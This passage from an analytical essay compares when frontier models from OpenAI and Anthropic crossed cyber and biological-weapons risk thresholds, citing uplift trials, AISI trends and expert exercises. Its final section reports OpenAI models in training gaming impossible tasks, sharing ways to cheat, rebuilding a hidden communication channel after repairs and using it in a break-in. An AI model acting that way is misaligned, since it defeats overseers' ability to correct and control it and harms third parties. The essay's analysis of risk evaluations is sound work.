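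The difference between users is harder to dismiss. The 2025 cyber evidence concerns a state-sponsored group, while the biology flags concerned beginners. A beginner with the same models might have achieved very little in cyber too, and nobody appears to have run a trial like Active Site's with novice hackers. A state biology laboratory might have gained more from a model than Active Site's novices did, because its staff could have recognized bad advice.

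METR's author also pointed out that the trial tested only whether novices could do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether models help expert teams would be harder, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups in biology or chemistry. Anthropic did not base this judgment on a laboratory trial with such a group, so the order in which capabilities arrived for skilled users is less certain than it appears from the list of incidents.

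AISI covers both biology and cyber, but its figures don't show which capability came first either. CSIS, drawing on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, says that models had passed expert scores on a range of biology and chemistry tests and beaten experts at some troubleshooting. For cyber, it cites AISI's finding that the length of task models can complete alone was doubling every few months. A comparison with experts and a task length have no common unit, so we can't tell from them which danger was closer.

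CSIS also mentions a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of people succeeded without a model, about 34% would succeed with one. This effect is large, but it was again measured on a written plan.

On the available evidence, models were doing substantial work in real cyberattacks before anyone had shown that they could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. Biology came first by the weaker standard that the first flags used, because by spring 2025 models could answer a beginner's questions about a known threat well enough to worry specialists.

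### The upper thresholds in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold in cyber, one level above High. It still treated the model as High in biology, as a precaution. Cyber had therefore overtaken biology in OpenAI's ratings, seven months after the company's first High flag in cyber and 14 months after its first in biology.

This is better evidence than a comparison between companies because OpenAI assessed one model under one framework, with one definition of severe harm. If the early flags had simply reflected a general lead in biological capability, biology should also have reached Critical first.

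However, the Critical thresholds may not be equally hard to reach. A model can show the required cyber ability in a simulation, but no developer can safely test from beginning to end whether a model could help create a new biological threat. Even a model with that ability might therefore not be labeled Critical for some time.

Anthropic's results show the same limit in biology. Its CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is firmer than the company's May 2025 statement on Opus 4, which said only that it had not ruled out such help. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed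 to develop novel weapons.

| Developer and model | Cyber | Known biological threats | Novel biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High, as a precaution | Below Critical |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | No threshold | CB-1 reached | CB-2 not reached |

The levels in the table match only roughly. CB-1 and OpenAI's High both concern a person with basic training and a known threat. But a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology by enabling an expert, while CB-2 requires that it be able to replace the expert. Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, its results cannot show cyber overtaking biology, however capable its models become. The wording has also changed, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

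In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 also did not reach CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes an exercise in which experts used the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

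No report in the exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. The model therefore saved experts a lot of time but did not make their plans workable. thezvi agreed that it fell short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have been high enough.

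Anthropic also seems to have changed how it handles uncertainty. In May 2025, it flagged Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 and raised no precautionary flag, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. If it had applied the 2025 rule to CB-2, Anthropic might have flagged biology at an upper threshold before OpenAI's cyber finding in September.

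In practice, Anthropic restricts biology as well as cyber. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and that organizations have to apply for fuller access. So the difference between CB-1 and CB-2 is a poor guide to how much help an ordinary user can get.

### Autonomy without a flag

The Hugging Face incident is also evidence about autonomy in the wider sense. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI's models had coordinated with one another for weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had accidentally given models in training impossible tasks, and they used shared infrastructure to exchange ways of cheating. The company noticed when this caused an outage, repaired the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

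Researchers proposed autonomy thresholds with abilities such as persisting after a shutdown and working together without instructions in mind. The models showed these abilities more than a year after the first biology flag, as the order of the flags would suggest, but they did not lead to an autonomy flag. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy only as a research topic, and the closest it came to a public warning about a threshold was its cyber finding on Astra two months later.
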